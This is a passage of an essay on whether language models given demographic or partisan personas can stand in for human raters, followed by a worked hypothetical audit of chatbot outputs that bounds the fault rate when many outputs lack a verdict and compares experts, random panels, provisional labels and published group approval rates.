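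In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) gave 23 models demographic personas and asked them to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They then compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings by 971 people.

Among models trained to follow instructions, the personas helped for some groups and hurt for others. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but telling a model to answer as a Black person raised its rating by 0.080. Women rated offensiveness about the same as everyone else, but a female persona raised the rating by 0.039. For both groups, the models matched real raters better without a persona. In the versions of these models without instruction training, personas helped for every group the researchers compared.

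That study did not include political parties. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) gave a small OpenAI model detailed partisan personas, and the simulated Democrats and Republicans felt further apart than real ones do in a national election survey. Removing the cue about feelings toward the parties made the gap match the survey's, but removing more information made it too small. Under an agreement rule, exaggerated personas would leave too many items undecided, and muted ones would agree where real partisans might not.

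The best evidence for simulation comes from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the average judgment of at least 50 members of that group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings, because individual ratings vary so much.

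This is consistent with the results on personas, because estimating a group's average is easier than reproducing its full range of opinions. Amin and colleagues also found that human annotators kept an advantage in a test of sensitivity to differences between groups, and an agreement rule depends on those differences. Suppose 90% of camp A and 30% of camp B would approve an answer, and a model predicts 60% for both. The model gets the overall average right if the camps are equal in size, but it wrongly predicts that most of camp B would approve.

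Simulated raters are therefore safer for choosing what people should look at, as in selecting AI-written notes, than for issuing verdicts. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes using human ratings to correct the models' estimates and collecting more human ratings from the groups whose ratings the models predict worst. People in those groups would then do more of the rating work.

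### An audit with 800 undecided outputs

In this hypothetical audit, a company randomly samples 2,000 of the outputs its chatbot produced in a month. Raters from both groups examine all of them. They reach a verdict on 1,200 and find 24 of those faulty. The other 800 have no verdict.

A fault rate of 2% (24/1,200) assumes that the undecided outputs are as good as the decided ones. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 1.2% (24/2,000), if none of the 800 undecided outputs is faulty, to 41.2% (824/2,000), if all of them are. Sampling error widens the range to roughly 0.8% to 43.4%. This range still assumes that every verdict is right. If the raters had wrongly passed another 60 faulty outputs, the upper limit before sampling error would be 44.2%.

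Random sampling gives every output the same chance of entering the audit, which avoids the bias that arises when users choose which answers to rate. But it doesn't make the camps agree. If the company examined 200,000 outputs and 40% still had no verdict, the sampling error would almost disappear and the range would remain about 1.2% to 41.2%.

### Who could control the undecided cases

The company could give the 800 outputs to experts. As with outside fact-checkers for Community Notes, this works best on questions that a public record can settle, and whoever picks the experts gains power over the verdicts. A profession whose members mostly belong to one camp could also gain control of the verdicts. Experts also disagree with each other. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the links they checked.

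A randomly drawn panel is harder to pack. But the larger camp will still have a majority on most panels and the smaller camp on the rest, so similar outputs could get opposite verdicts depending on the draw. Giving each camp the same number of seats removes the larger camp's advantage, but the panel can then deadlock again unless discussion changes some minds. The organizer can also bias the panel by deciding who is eligible, and activists can gain influence if they accept invitations more often than other people.

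A provisional label would give users some information while rating continues, but it would also affect the ratings. As described earlier, displaying a note on X divided its raters further, and Chuai and colleagues found this effect especially strong on political posts. If removing the label requires both camps to agree, whichever camp gets a label up first can keep it there. If the label expires without agreement, its opponents can get it removed by waiting.

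The company could avoid choosing between the groups by publishing each one's approval rate and main reasons. This would not raise coverage, and it could make a settled fact look disputed, as with the Los Angeles vote count. The company would also decide which groups to show, so it could hide a disagreement by leaving out the groups involved.

An audit can combine two of these methods, because estimating the fault rate doesn't require a verdict on every output. Suppose each camp appoints a team of experts, and both teams check the same random 200 of the 800 undecided outputs. Camp A's team finds 30 faulty, which implies 120 among the 800 and an overall rate of 7.2%. Camp B's team finds 90 faulty, which implies 360 and an overall rate of 19.2%. The company can publish both figures, each with a sampling error of a few percentage points. Neither camp controls the result, and the range from 7.2%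 to 19.2% is much narrower than the original one. The true rate could still lie outside this range if both teams make the same mistakes.
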